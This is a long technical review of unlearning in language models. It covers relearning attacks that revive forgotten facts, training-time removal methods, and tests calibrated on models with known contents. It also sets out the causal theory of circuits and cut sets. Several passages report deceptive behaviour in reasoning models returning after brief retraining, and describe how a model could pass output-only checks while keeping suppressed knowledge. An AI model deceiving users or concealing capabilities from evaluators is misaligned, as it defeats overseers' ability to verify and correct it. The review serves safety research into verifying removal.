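Forgotten facts can return after training on data that contains none of them, even when the data is about something else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on a related subject lost most of its advantage over unrelated text when every dataset got the same number of training steps and the comparison used the highest score during training instead of the last. In one comparison, "Lorem ipsum" filler revived nearly as much forgotten *Harry Potter* text as writing about the books did. Work on an earlier benchmark had attributed the recovery mainly to shared subject matter, such as text about wizards reviving passages from the books, but that benchmark had given some datasets more training steps than others.

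Sentence form mattered more than subject in bringing back forgotten knowledge. Researchers made a model forget the full names of ten fictitious authors, then trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions about different authors' names, worded like the forgotten ones. Training on the similarly worded questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. At one of the amounts of gradient ascent tested, it revived names within a few steps, while training on facts about the same authors revived none.

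In the preventer equation, $S$ seems to depend partly on the form of a question. Retraining the model to answer questions of that form weakens $S$ for all of them. The researchers' remedy is consistent with this, since rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced the return of the facts. Their experiments do not identify an inhibitor inside the network, so the link to the neurons in *Erase or Hide?* is plausible but untested.

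*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) describes a way to look for hidden knowledge without retraining the model. It compares the model's activations on a question about a named person or work with its activations on the same question without the name. The differences point in similar directions for subjects the model knows and scatter for invented ones. This separated *Harry Potter* from fictitious authors in all ten models tested. After unlearning, more scatter was associated with less recovery of the knowledge through examples in the prompt (a correlation of about −0.5), but for other recovery methods the correlation was sometimes positive. The measure may help to choose which models to test further, but it can't replace those tests.

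### Later unlearning methods

Since 2024, researchers have developed many unlearning methods meant to withstand retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that adding a technique called MCU to existing methods consistently lowered recovery of the removed knowledge on questions about hazardous biology, computer security and the years of events. Combining MCU with another technique, CIR, lowered recovery further. CIR alone had not fully prevented recovery.

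Whether unlearned knowledge appears to be gone depends largely on how thoroughly testers try to recover it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods for unlearning hazardous biology and found that none prevented relearning once the tests covered a wide enough range of training settings, though some had never been claimed to prevent it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared retraining on retained material, on forgotten material, and on both together. Retraining on both recovered the most for every unlearning method. A model could look robust when retrained on retained material alone, yet recover most of the forgotten content when retrained on both.

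The pattern is similar when the target is a behaviour instead of a fact. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a hardened version of the reasoning model QwQ gave deceptive answers about 4% of the time after retraining on ten examples of deception, and about 84% of the time after twenty-five. A second model, R1, resisted retraining better, with a rate of about 24% in the one reported case. If QwQ had been tested with only ten examples, the deceptive behaviour would have appeared to be removed.

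### Regrowth after deletion

A behaviour that returns after retraining need not have survived. The network may have lost the old mechanism and learned a new one.

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, repeatedly deleted and retrained deception in DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model. In each of ten cycles, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret, identified features that were more active on false statements than on true ones. Kapelko deleted up to 50 of them and then trained the model on 1,000 deceptive statements. A "deception score", based on how strongly such features respond to false statements, fell sharply after each deletion but recovered within a few rounds of training, and it showed no lasting decline over the ten cycles.

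Kapelko calls this "functional regeneration" and takes it as evidence that deception is redundant and spread across the network. The experiment cannot show that, because training a model directly on deceptive statements would teach deception even to a network that had never had it. Recovery therefore does not imply that anything survived. The score also measures features rather than lies, and the experiment had no control that deleted random features.

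Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, mostly during retraining. Retraining also changed the network's internal features so much that the list of features from one cycle was useless in the next. In some cycles, the function returned to features that the experimenter had already deleted. Further training therefore makes a list of deleted components a less reliable record of removal.

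Comparing how quickly the edited network and a never-taught model learn the knowledge can help show whether it survived the edit or was learned again from scratch. Faster learning by the edited network suggests that some of the knowledge remained, whereas we would expect similar speeds if it had really been deleted.

### Leaving the material out of training

The most durable results come from intervening during training, before the network has stored the same knowledge in several places. The simplest method is to filter the material out of the training data. Another is to confine the knowledge to a known part of the network, which can then be deleted. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) controlled which parts of a network learned from which data, then deleted the parts that had learned about viruses. After a little retraining on virology, the model was still much worse at the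 subject than before the deletion, while its performance on general text had hardly changed.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this idea with a model of 254 million parameters and the English Wikipedia:

1. Reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for biology.
2. When the model trains on articles labelled as biology, update only the reserved parts.
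3. When it trains on articles labelled as other subjects, switch the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. After training, set the reserved parts to zero.

The procedure tries to store knowledge of the target subject only in the reserved parts. It tolerates some labelling errors, because unlabelled text on the subject tends to update those parts anyway. After the reserved parts were deleted, the model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model's biology performance. A model trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. Deletion was thus about as durable as filtering the training data. The procedure requires about 6% more computation, and developers must choose the target before training begins.

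Two studies allow a rough comparison across methods. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about the target subject instead of whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and ran gradient ascent on some of them at regular intervals throughout pretraining. The table shows how much retraining each method withstood, as a multiple of what document filtering withstood in the same study.

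| Method | Shilov and colleagues, 254M parameters | Rathi and Radford, 1.8B parameters | Glarou and Jaggi, 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.47 (added to filtering) |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confining, then deleting | 1.08 | – | – |
| Token filtering | – | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | – | – | 20.4 |

RMU is less durable than filtering when used instead of it, and adds little when used on top of it. Suppression during pretraining was 3 times as durable as filtering at 113 million parameters and 20 times as durable at a billion. The variation in the figures for token filtering shows how much such ratios depend on the data, the filter and the model.

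The absolute amounts of text are small. Among Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the filtered one needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly a short novel's length, to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. It can hardly have learned medicine from so little text, so it probably adapted mostly to the papers' style. The model with suppression needed 2.09 million tokens, still only about 0.01% of its pretraining data. It still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions at the end of a longer test.

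Slow relearning also does not prove that the knowledge was removed. The filtered model is close to one that was never taught medicine, yet the suppressed model relearned twenty times more slowly. Knowing less medicine cannot by itself explain this difference, so gradient ascent must have changed the network in a way that hinders learning. That may be useful to a developer who wants to release the weights, but a model that is hard to retrain could still hold the knowledge that a relearning test is meant to detect.

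## Tests calibrated on models whose contents are known

A probe may find no trace of a fact because the fact is gone or because the probe is too simple to detect it. Similarly, a model may relearn slowly because it lost the knowledge or because unlearning made it hard to train. To interpret such results, researchers first need to know how each test behaves on models known to have the knowledge and models known to lack it.

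In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on 12 scores computed from a model's answers and output probabilities. They trained 30 models on facts about fictitious authors and 30 on similar material without those facts, then measured how well each score separated the two groups. The scores' AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take images as well as text.

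To verify removal, a test has to distinguish a model that was taught the knowledge from one that never was. It also has to recognise a model that has the knowledge but doesn't show it, which is harder.

### Present, absent and suppressed anchors

Kaleem built reference models, called anchors, for all three cases:

- The **present anchor** learned a set of facts and never underwent unlearning.
- The **absent anchor** is a never-taught model, trained from the same starting point.
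- The **suppressed anchor** has stopped giving the answers but still holds the facts in its lower layers.

To make a suppressed anchor, Kaleem took the present anchor, froze the lower layers and ran NPO on the rest. NPO could change only the last layer in some versions and roughly the last quarter of the network in others. The frozen layers keep the same weights and inputs, so they compute exactly the same residual stream for every prompt. Whatever that stream encoded about the facts is still there, even if the model rarely gives the answers.

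Freezing the lower layers doesn't by itself prove that they already held the facts, because the original training had changed every layer. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by teaching facts only to the layers they later froze. For Kaleem's models, the evidence comes from the internal tests described below, which detect the answers in the frozen layers.

The facts concern 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities whose names are single tokens. The present anchor learned the birth cities of 108 of them, 48 to be forgotten later and 60 to be kept. The other 48 are controls that no anchor learned about. Kaleem used two models, GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 28 layers and 596 million parameters. The present anchors correctly answered every question about the 48 people to be forgotten, while the absent anchors correctly answered 2% to 6%, close to the 8% expected from guessing.

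Knowing a model's contents also helps catch measurement errors. In an earlier version of the study, a bug in how the code padded short prompts made GPT-2's present anchor appear to contain only 38% of the facts to be forgotten. After the fix, the figure was 100%.

### A matched operating point

Stronger unlearning usually does more damage to the rest of the model, so a comparison between a lightly unlearned model and a wrecked one would mix up forgetting and damage. Kaleem therefore compared models at the earliest point in unlearning that met three conditions:

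- accuracy on the forget people is at most 15%
- accuracy on the people to be kept is at least 80% of the present anchor's
- perplexity on ordinary sentences is at most 1.2 times the present anchor's

The suppressed anchors reached this point easily, but the real unlearning methods often didn't. Gradient difference reached it on neither model. RMU reached it only on Qwen3, just inside the limits. NPO reached it in two of three runs on GPT-2, but on Qwen3 Kaleem had to raise the perplexity limit to 1.35 to include all three runs.

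### Which tests detect suppression

Every test gives each forget person a score. Kaleem compared a model's scores with the absent anchor's using AUROC (also called AUC), counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the test does not distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts. Values near 1 mean the model nearly always scores higher, and values near 0 mean it nearly always scores lower. Two more never-taught models, trained with different random seeds, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.56 on GPT-2, so values in that range may be noise.

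Three of the tests look inside the model or retrain it:

- A *linear probe* predicts the city from the residual stream at one layer. Kaleem scored each person only with probes trained on other people, so that no probe could memorise the answer.
- The *logit lens* gives the right city's log-probability at each layer. The score is its peak over the middle layers.
- *Relearning gain* is the rise in accuracy on half of the forget people after training on the other half, compared with the rise after training on the never-taught controls.

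The suppressed anchors scored as follows against the absent anchor:

| Test | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions worded as in training | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Answers to reworded questions | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 (both models) | |

The result in the first row is partly due to the study's design, because Kaleem selected models that answered at most 15% of those questions correctly. The reworded questions are a fairer test of behaviour, but they also barely separate the anchors. All three internal tests separate them, though relearning gain does so least clearly.

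Another test failed, evidently because the distance that activations move is a poor guide to what they still encode. In an unpublished version of the study, a change counted as specific to the forgotten facts if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far for people the model was meant to forget as for controls. Kaleem tried this rule on LEACE, a method that provably removes all information a linear classifier could use. On GPT-2 the ratio never exceeded 1.40, so the rule rejected a known removal. On Qwen3 the rule accepted a suppressed anchor in which 27 of the 28 layers were unchanged.

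### When probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the tests that had passed to real unlearning methods:

| Test | NPO, GPT-2 small | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that the probes score the facts at the level of a model that was never taught them, while relearning shows that they survive. This is convincing for RMU, where the gap is wide, although it rests on a single run. It is much less convincing for NPO on Qwen3, where the two ranges overlap and an AUROC of about 0.6 counts as absence in one test and survival in the other. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one absent anchor, so it is unknown how much the relearning score varies between never-taught models.

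The larger contrast that Kaleem reports for NPO comes from a scale that puts the absent anchor at 0 and the present anchor at 1. NPO scores 0.01 to 0.11 with probes at three quarters of Qwen3's depth and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. But RMU scores 3.2 with relearning, which would mean it relearns faster than the present anchor. The scale is probably unreliable for relearning because the present anchor can already answer the questions and has little room to improve, and Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable.

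A linear probe may miss knowledge that relearning brings back because the knowledge remains in a form the probe can't detect. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a toy network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature. When they froze the part that computes the four numbers, a linear probe still detected the feature well, with an AUROC of 0.867. When every layer could change, the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.511, but a more flexible classifier built from decision trees still reached 0.722. Adding a little random noise reduced that to 0.502, so the remaining signal was faint.

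The result shows a weakness in the suppressed anchors. Their frozen layers keep the facts in a form that linear probes can detect, but real unlearning usually changes those layers too. Samanta and colleagues found that training only the other 15 outputs weakened the hidden feature, because the feature interfered with those outputs. A probe can therefore detect the facts in the frozen anchors and still miss knowledge in a model whose lower layers have changed.

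Stronger decoders can find more in language models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder for each layer of an unlearned model on part of the forget set and recovered content from the rest, on three standard benchmarks. A decoder this flexible can also learn related facts during training, so its score means little unless the same test is run on a model that was never taught the content. Stronger probes also don't always help. Dorna and colleagues got such low scores from probing that they could see no pattern.

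### What fast relearning proves

Kaleem's relearning test follows the same logic as Deeb and Roger's. If accuracy on people left out of the retraining rises well above guessing, the weights still held information about them.

The control training on never-taught people shows how much of the rise in accuracy comes from practice with this type of question. But subtracting the control's rise may remove too much. Yoon and colleagues revived forgotten names by training on similarly worded questions about other people, and training on the controls could likewise revive forgotten cities. Accuracy would then rise after both kinds of training, and the difference would be small even though the knowledge had survived. A small difference is therefore weak evidence of removal, although a clear gain over the control is good evidence of survival.

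Relearning material faster than a model that was never taught it is weaker evidence. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. In their most fully described example, a model trained on German was switched to French until its German was no better than if it had ignored the audio. It then relearned German to a fixed accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model trained only on French. Training first on English instead of German gave almost no such advantage, so the saving depended on the earlier German training.

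The saving came mainly from the earliest layers, which process sounds before the network identifies speech units, and it shrank most when Plantinga and colleagues swapped those layers with the French-only model's. What survived helped the network relearn German but was far from an intact ability to transcribe it. Hermann Ebbinghaus described a similar effect in people, called savings, in 1885. Fast relearning thus shows that earlier training left something behind, but not necessarily the capability itself.

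Part of the relearning speed can also come from a network's general usefulness. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) retrained the last layer of image classifiers to recognise a forgotten class again, using synthetic data instead of real images. Several unlearned classifiers recovered the class, but only some recovered it better than a classifier originally trained without it. Only this advantage suggests that something specific to the class survived.

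### Answers less likely than if never learned

A model that never learned where a person was born would not be expected to give the true city an especially low probability, but the unlearned models in Kaleem's study did. The table shows how far their log-probability for the true city fell below the absent anchor's, in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Model | Drop for never-taught controls | Further drop for forget people |
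|---|---|---|
| Suppressed anchors, GPT-2 | 10.0–14.1 | 8.6–22.7 |
| NPO, GPT-2 | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 |
| Suppressed anchors, Qwen3 | 13.4–21.4 | 38.8–44.3 |
| NPO, Qwen3 | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 |
| RMU, Qwen3 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The drop for controls reflects general damage, and the further drop is specific to the forgotten people. Even with RMU, the mildest case, the correct city was about 2,400 times less likely than in the never-taught model. The AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model, including those that the probes could not distinguish from a never-taught one. The test needs only output probabilities and a never-taught model for comparison.

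An added inhibitor, like the preventer in the previous section, would be expected to cause this over-suppression. But over-suppression doesn't prove that the model still encodes which city is right, since the model might lower the probability of every city name whenever a forgotten person is mentioned. Comparing the right city with the 11 wrong ones for the same person would help settle this. Developers can also stop unlearning once the probability has fallen to the level of a model that was never taught the fact, as Dorna and colleagues suggest. There would then be no over-suppression to detect, even if the knowledge remained.

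### Comparison with a matched retrained model

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) compared 820 unlearned models with models that had never been taught the facts to be forgotten. They used nine small language models with five random seeds each, for 45 combinations. In each combination, a model learned four nonsense facts to forget and four to keep, and a matched retrained model received the same training without the four facts to forget.

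Researchers often judge unlearning by checking that the unlearned model gives nearly the same probabilities as the retrained model on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that models that did well on this measure still held much of the knowledge. On new wordings, their loss on the facts they were meant to forget was 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned them, which makes the answers about 17 times more likely.

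Kaleem equates this gap with over-suppression, but it goes in the opposite direction, because a lower loss means a higher probability. The same study also found that gradient ascent and NPO can push the loss on forgotten facts far above the retrained model's, which is a closer match to over-suppression.

Yang and Yeung also applied their own criteria to models with known contents, and one set of criteria failed badly. Among other things, it required the loss on the facts to be kept to be within 0.5 nats of a perfect score. The retrained models met the full set in only 1 of 45 combinations. Even the taught models, which had learned those facts and never undergone unlearning, missed the 0.5-nat limit in 41. Without this check, one might have blamed the unlearning methods for failing a standard that properly retrained models almost never met.

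A simpler screen did much better, and it doesn't need the retrained model. For each forgotten fact, it measures

$$\Delta = \text{loss in the unlearned model} - \text{loss in the original base model}$$

on new wordings, and does the same for nonsense facts that no model ever learned. If $\Delta$ is significantly lower for the forgotten facts, the unlearned model probably still knows them and the screen rejects it. The screen rejected the taught model in all 45 combinations and accepted the retrained one in 44.

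The number of never-learned facts turned out to be crucial. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-learned ones, the smallest p-value that the ranking test can produce is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four facts of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Because the screen tests up to 20 models at once, a p-value must be 1/400 or less before the screen can reject any of them. It therefore could not reject a model, however much the model retained, and it passed all 820. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498 models.

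Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed were as close to the never-learned level as retrained models typically are to each other. That tolerance is fairly wide, at 0.93 nats, because repeating the same training gives slightly different results. Comparisons with a never-taught baseline should therefore use several retrained models.

### Why outputs alone cannot certify removal

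In some combinations, models passed the screen even though their knowledge had been deliberately suppressed and not removed. Yang and Yeung connect this to a limit on any test that uses a finite number of queries. For any finite list of questions, there could be a model that answers those questions as a never-taught model would and every other question as the taught model would. It would pass the test with its knowledge intact. Uddin and colleagues' proof about narrow spikes between test points supports a similar limit for continuous inputs.

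The argument covers tests that use only a model's outputs, have no retrained model for comparison, and must work for every possible model. It does not address what testers could certify if they inspected the weights, knew how the developer had trained the model, or chose their questions adaptively or at random. An ordinary unlearning method is also unlikely to produce a model that fits a hidden list of questions so exactly. Yang and Yeung therefore recommend the screen for comparing the models that unlearning methods normally produce, not for protecting against someone trying to cheat.

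Facts that a model can partly guess cause a different problem. On TOFU, the questions about fictitious authors, even the retrained model had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on entirely new questions. The screen required unlearned models to reach the higher figure, so it rejected all of them. Yang and Yeung prove that, under their assumptions, one can choose a properly unlearned model without a retrained one only if the retrained model's performance can be inferred from other measurements.

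### How far the calibration carries over

Both studies used small models, with at most 596 million parameters in Kaleem's and 1.7 billion in Yang and Yeung's main experiments. Kaleem's facts were single-token birth cities, and each of Yang and Yeung's combinations had only four facts to forget. Some of Kaleem's results rest on one or two runs. The same tests may not work as well on a skill such as programming, which has no single right token and no clear division into independent facts.

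The never-taught model is also usually unavailable because retraining is expensive. Developers could fine-tune a large model on invented facts and build all three anchors from it, which would be much cheaper than repeating its pretraining. But Deeb and Roger found that some unlearning methods that worked fairly well on recently taught facts left most pretrained knowledge recoverable. A test calibrated on invented facts might likewise miss knowledge from pretraining.

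### An anchor with several planted routes

A suppressed anchor is only one way removal can fail. NPO has blocked the upper layers that carry the anchor's facts to the output, and the anchor has no deliberately built second route. Real models can have parallel routes. Makou and colleagues cite a finding that, when a model reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. Facts can also support one another. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats each forgotten fact as something a model could reconstruct through several chains of other facts, and counts a chain as broken when at least one link is gone.

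*Conditional Co-Ablation* checked its search against the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small, which are the closest thing to a known answer for redundancy. But researchers discovered those heads rather than building them in, and the list is probably incomplete.

Researchers can already plant a mechanism in a model using the compiler *Tracr* (2023) or *InterpBench* (2024), which trains transformers to contain a known circuit while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinary models. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) planted an unwanted behaviour in chosen units of a small add-on to a language model. Ablating those units removed the behaviour on every held-out prompt, but several subsets of units could produce it, so planting one mechanism can create unintended redundancy.

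Teaching a model each fact in several wordings is unlikely, by itself, to create parallel routes to the fact that resist removal. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* that facts taught in several wordings were easier to unlearn than facts taught in one.

A more promising design would borrow from gradient routing and reserve two separate groups of components:

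1. Teach the facts to group 1 with group 2 switched off.
2. Teach the same facts to group 2 with group 1 switched off.
3. Check that the model still answers after the deletion of either group, and that it falls to the never-taught level after the deletion of both.
4. Retrain the model without both groups on half of the facts, to make sure that the rest of the network didn't learn the other half.

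The same model would then provide several anchors:

| State of the planted routes | Answers on the test prompts | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both working | Yes | Present |
| Route 1 deleted, route 2 blocked by later layers | No | Present |
| Route 1 deleted, route 2 active only on another type of prompt | No | Present |
| Both deleted | No | Absent |

The middle two rows are the difficult cases. To build the case in the third row, researchers would also have to train group 2 to stay inactive on the test prompts. A relearning test might detect the blocked route but miss the dormant one, because retraining on the test prompts would remove the block but might never activate group 2. Kaleem's anchors cannot reveal this failure.

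## What each intervention design can certify

One well-chosen intervention can show that a component causes a behaviour, but no single intervention can show that deleting the component removes the behaviour. One is enough, however, to show that the behaviour remains.

### Causes need one contingency, removal needs all of them

Leaving out the minimality condition, Halpern's modified definition makes $X = x$ a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ that actually occurs if

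$$\exists W\;\exists x':\quad [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^*]\;\neg\varphi$$

This is an existential claim. It is true if, for at least one set of other variables, changing $X$ while holding that set at its actual values prevents the outcome.

A claim of removal is universal. If $N_S$ is the network after the deletion of a set of components $S$, the claim is

$$\forall u \in U\;\;\forall i \in I\;\;\forall t \in T:\quad N_S \text{ lacks the behaviour on input } u, \text{ under intervention } i, \text{ after training } t$$

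where $U$, $I$ and $T$ are the stated ranges of inputs, interventions and further training. Both $I$ and $T$ include doing nothing.

The toy backup network, in which B comes on only if A is off, separates the two claims:

| Intervention | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Delete A and freeze B at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete A only | 1 | 1 |

A counts as a cause of Y because of the second row. But deleting A alone leaves Y on for every input, so it does not remove the behaviour.

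This contrast is an inference from Halpern's definition, which was not designed as a guide to deletion. Halpern does not draw it, but it applies to real experiments. An experimenter who deletes A and freezes B has changed the network in two places, but the network people later use has only the deletion. A developer could hardly keep the freeze in a language model, because the freeze copies activations from an intact model running on the same prompt. Measuring a direct effect involves the same freeze, so a large direct effect shows that a component is a cause, but not what would happen after its deletion.

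A failed search is weak evidence that a component is not a cause or that a behaviour cannot be brought back. The outcome may still depend on the component in a contingency nobody has found, and some input may still bring the behaviour back unless the search covered the whole stated range of inputs.

### Routes and cut sets

Suppose that on some input the behaviour occurs with a certain set of components intact and all the others deleted. Call that set a route. A cut set has to include at least one component of every route:

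$$S \cap R \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every route } R$$

A cut set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a cut set.

Consider a network with four components and three overlapping routes, A–B, B–C and C–D:

$$Y = (A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C) \vee (C \wedge D)$$

With all four components on, deleting any one of them leaves Y on. Deleting two gives mixed results:

| Deleted | Route still intact | Y |
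|---|---|---|
| A and B | C–D | On |
| A and C | None | Off |
| A and D | B–C | On |
| B and C | None | Off |
| B and D | None | Off |
| C and D | A–B | On |

The minimal cut sets are {A, C}, {B, C} and {B, D}. Whether deleting a whole circuit stops the behaviour depends on which circuit the search returns. Deleting B–C stops it, but deleting A–B leaves C–D in place. Deletion can also fail when some circuits are unknown. Someone who had found only A–B and B–C might delete B, which is in both, and C–D would keep Y on.

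The relation also holds in reverse. The smallest sets that share a component with all three cut sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}, which are the routes. A complete list of the routes therefore determines the cut sets, and vice versa. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, likewise define a necessary circuit as one that shares a component with every sufficient circuit.

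An example from Halpern shows when causes and cut sets coincide. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The verdict depends on how much pollutant is enough to kill them:

| Lethal amount | Causes under the modified definition | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A; B | {A}; {B} |
| 80 kg | A | {A} |
| 50 kg | A and B together | {A, B} |

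The two lists are the same because neither company reacts to the other. Suppose instead that the lethal amount is 80 kilograms and that B would dump 100 if A stopped. With B held at its actual 60 kilograms, A still counts as a cause by itself, but saving the fish now requires stopping both companies. The causes of a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to what must be deleted mainly when later components respond to the deletion.

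### Overlapping routes in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two overlapping circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. They have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which they share only 96. Each is a route because it solves the task perfectly with every other connection set to zero.

When the first circuit was deleted and everything else was left in place, the second did not keep the task working: accuracy was 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Deleting the second circuit instead gave 45.8%. The search had rewarded circuits whose deletion breaks the task, so these two are not typical of all routes. The 96 shared connections may include some that every route needs, or the leftover connections may interfere with a route that would otherwise work. In either case, a small overlap between circuits doesn't make them independent.

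Cut sets also vary with the input. When Yavuz patched neurons to change a model's answer, the smallest set that worked ranged from one to six neurons in Qwen3-1.7B and from one to eight in Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the question. A group chosen for one question still worked on rewordings of it but had much less effect on other questions. To remove a capability, a deletion has to cut every route on every input in the stated range.

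### Why the duality needs monotone effects

Effects are monotone if deleting more components can never bring a behaviour back. Under this assumption, if a single joint ablation of a set of components S stops the behaviour on some input, then S includes at least one component of every route that could produce the behaviour on that input. Any route that avoided S would still be intact, and the other components could not stop it from working, so the behaviour would have continued. Monotonicity also means that no further deletion can restore the behaviour on that input.

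Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small network that breaks the assumption. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The output is on if an odd number of components are on, an operation called XOR and written $\oplus$. The components have these values:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| First | $x_2$ |
| Second and third | $x_1$ each |
| Fourth and fifth | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ each |
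| Sixth | Always 0 |

The second and third components cancel each other, as do the fourth and fifth, so the network outputs $x_2$. The first component is a route because it can produce this output alone. But deleting only the second component changes the output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is wrong whenever $x_1$ is on. Deleting the third component as well restores the output to $x_2$.

Deleting the second component breaks the behaviour, but that component is not a cut set. When effects are not monotone, a successful ablation supports a claim only about that exact state of the network, not about what would happen after further deletions. If the deleted set hits every route, further deletions can't restore the behaviour, because no working route remains for them to expose. However, a single ablation can't show that a set hits every route.

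Language models can break the assumption too. In an experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ablating all of GPT-2 small's heads did less damage than ablating 26 of them. Niels and Iván's *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* likewise shows that removing components can make some incomplete circuits complete.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity with a stricter test for circuits. A circuit passes only if its output stays close to the full network's for every input in a given range and every combination of values that the other components might take within their own range. Adding a component to such a circuit can't break it, because the circuit already tolerates any value the component could produce. This argument requires the range of component values to include every mixture of values from different inputs.

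Under these conditions they prove a duality between circuits and "blocking sets". A smallest set that shares an element with every blocking set is a smallest circuit, and the same holds with circuits and blocking sets swapped. Their algorithm first finds small blocking sets, then uses them to work out how small a circuit could be.

However, a blocking set is not enough to support a removal claim. It guarantees only that some replacement values within the range move the output away from the full network's. Removal requires the behaviour to be absent on every input after the specific deletion researchers made. Similar proof methods could test for that absence, but the published results concern circuits that explain a network.

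In tests of the method on four kinds of image classifier, a solver was used to prove that circuits hold over a continuous range around each test image. Circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs held over the range in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits held in all cases and were slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they averaged 19.2 filters, compared with 16.5 for the circuits chosen by sampling. Finding a proven circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with less than a second by sampling. Current solvers cannot handle large language models.

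*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the choice of components is stable. It leaves out components whose selection is unstable, which made circuits for image classes more accurate and up to 80% smaller. This could be a disadvantage for removal, because a search may pick a different one of several interchangeable duplicates each time, and the method could then leave them all out.

### How hard the search is

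No known method finds actual causes quickly in every case. Computer scientists classify such problems by the kind of proof an answer would need. A computer can quickly check a short proof of every "yes" answer in an NP problem, and of every "no" answer in a co-NP problem. A problem in the class $\Sigma_2^P$ asks whether some first choice works whatever second choice follows it. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class.

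Halpern gives these results for deciding whether something is a cause:

| Definition | Complexity | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Some contingency must pass every check in part (b) |
| Updated | $D_2^P$-complete | The same search, plus a check that no smaller part is a cause |
| Modified | $D_1^P$-complete | An NP search for variables to freeze, plus a co-NP check of minimality |
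| Modified, one variable | NP-complete | The search only, as a single variable has no smaller part |

Checking a proposed cut set has the form of a co-NP problem, since one input on which the behaviour survives is a short proof that the set fails. Finding a cut set of limited size looks harder, because it requires deciding whether some set of that size works on every input, which has the form of a $\Sigma_2^P$ problem.

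Adolfi and colleagues studied circuit discovery in multilayer perceptrons, the simple networks that also form part of a transformer. They proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard or $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. Several stay hard even when the network has few layers, and several are hard to approximate. Weaker goals are easier. A quasi-minimal circuit must contain at least one component whose loss would break it. A binary search can find such a circuit among 144 attention heads in about eight tests, but the guarantee covers only that component.

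These results cover the worst case, and searches may go better in practice. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, give up exactness for speed. Their basic algorithm needs a way to test whether an intervention prevents the outcome and a score for how close it came. It extends only the most promising interventions. In a language model, an ablation could serve as the test and the logit difference as the score, but they tried the method only on much smaller systems.

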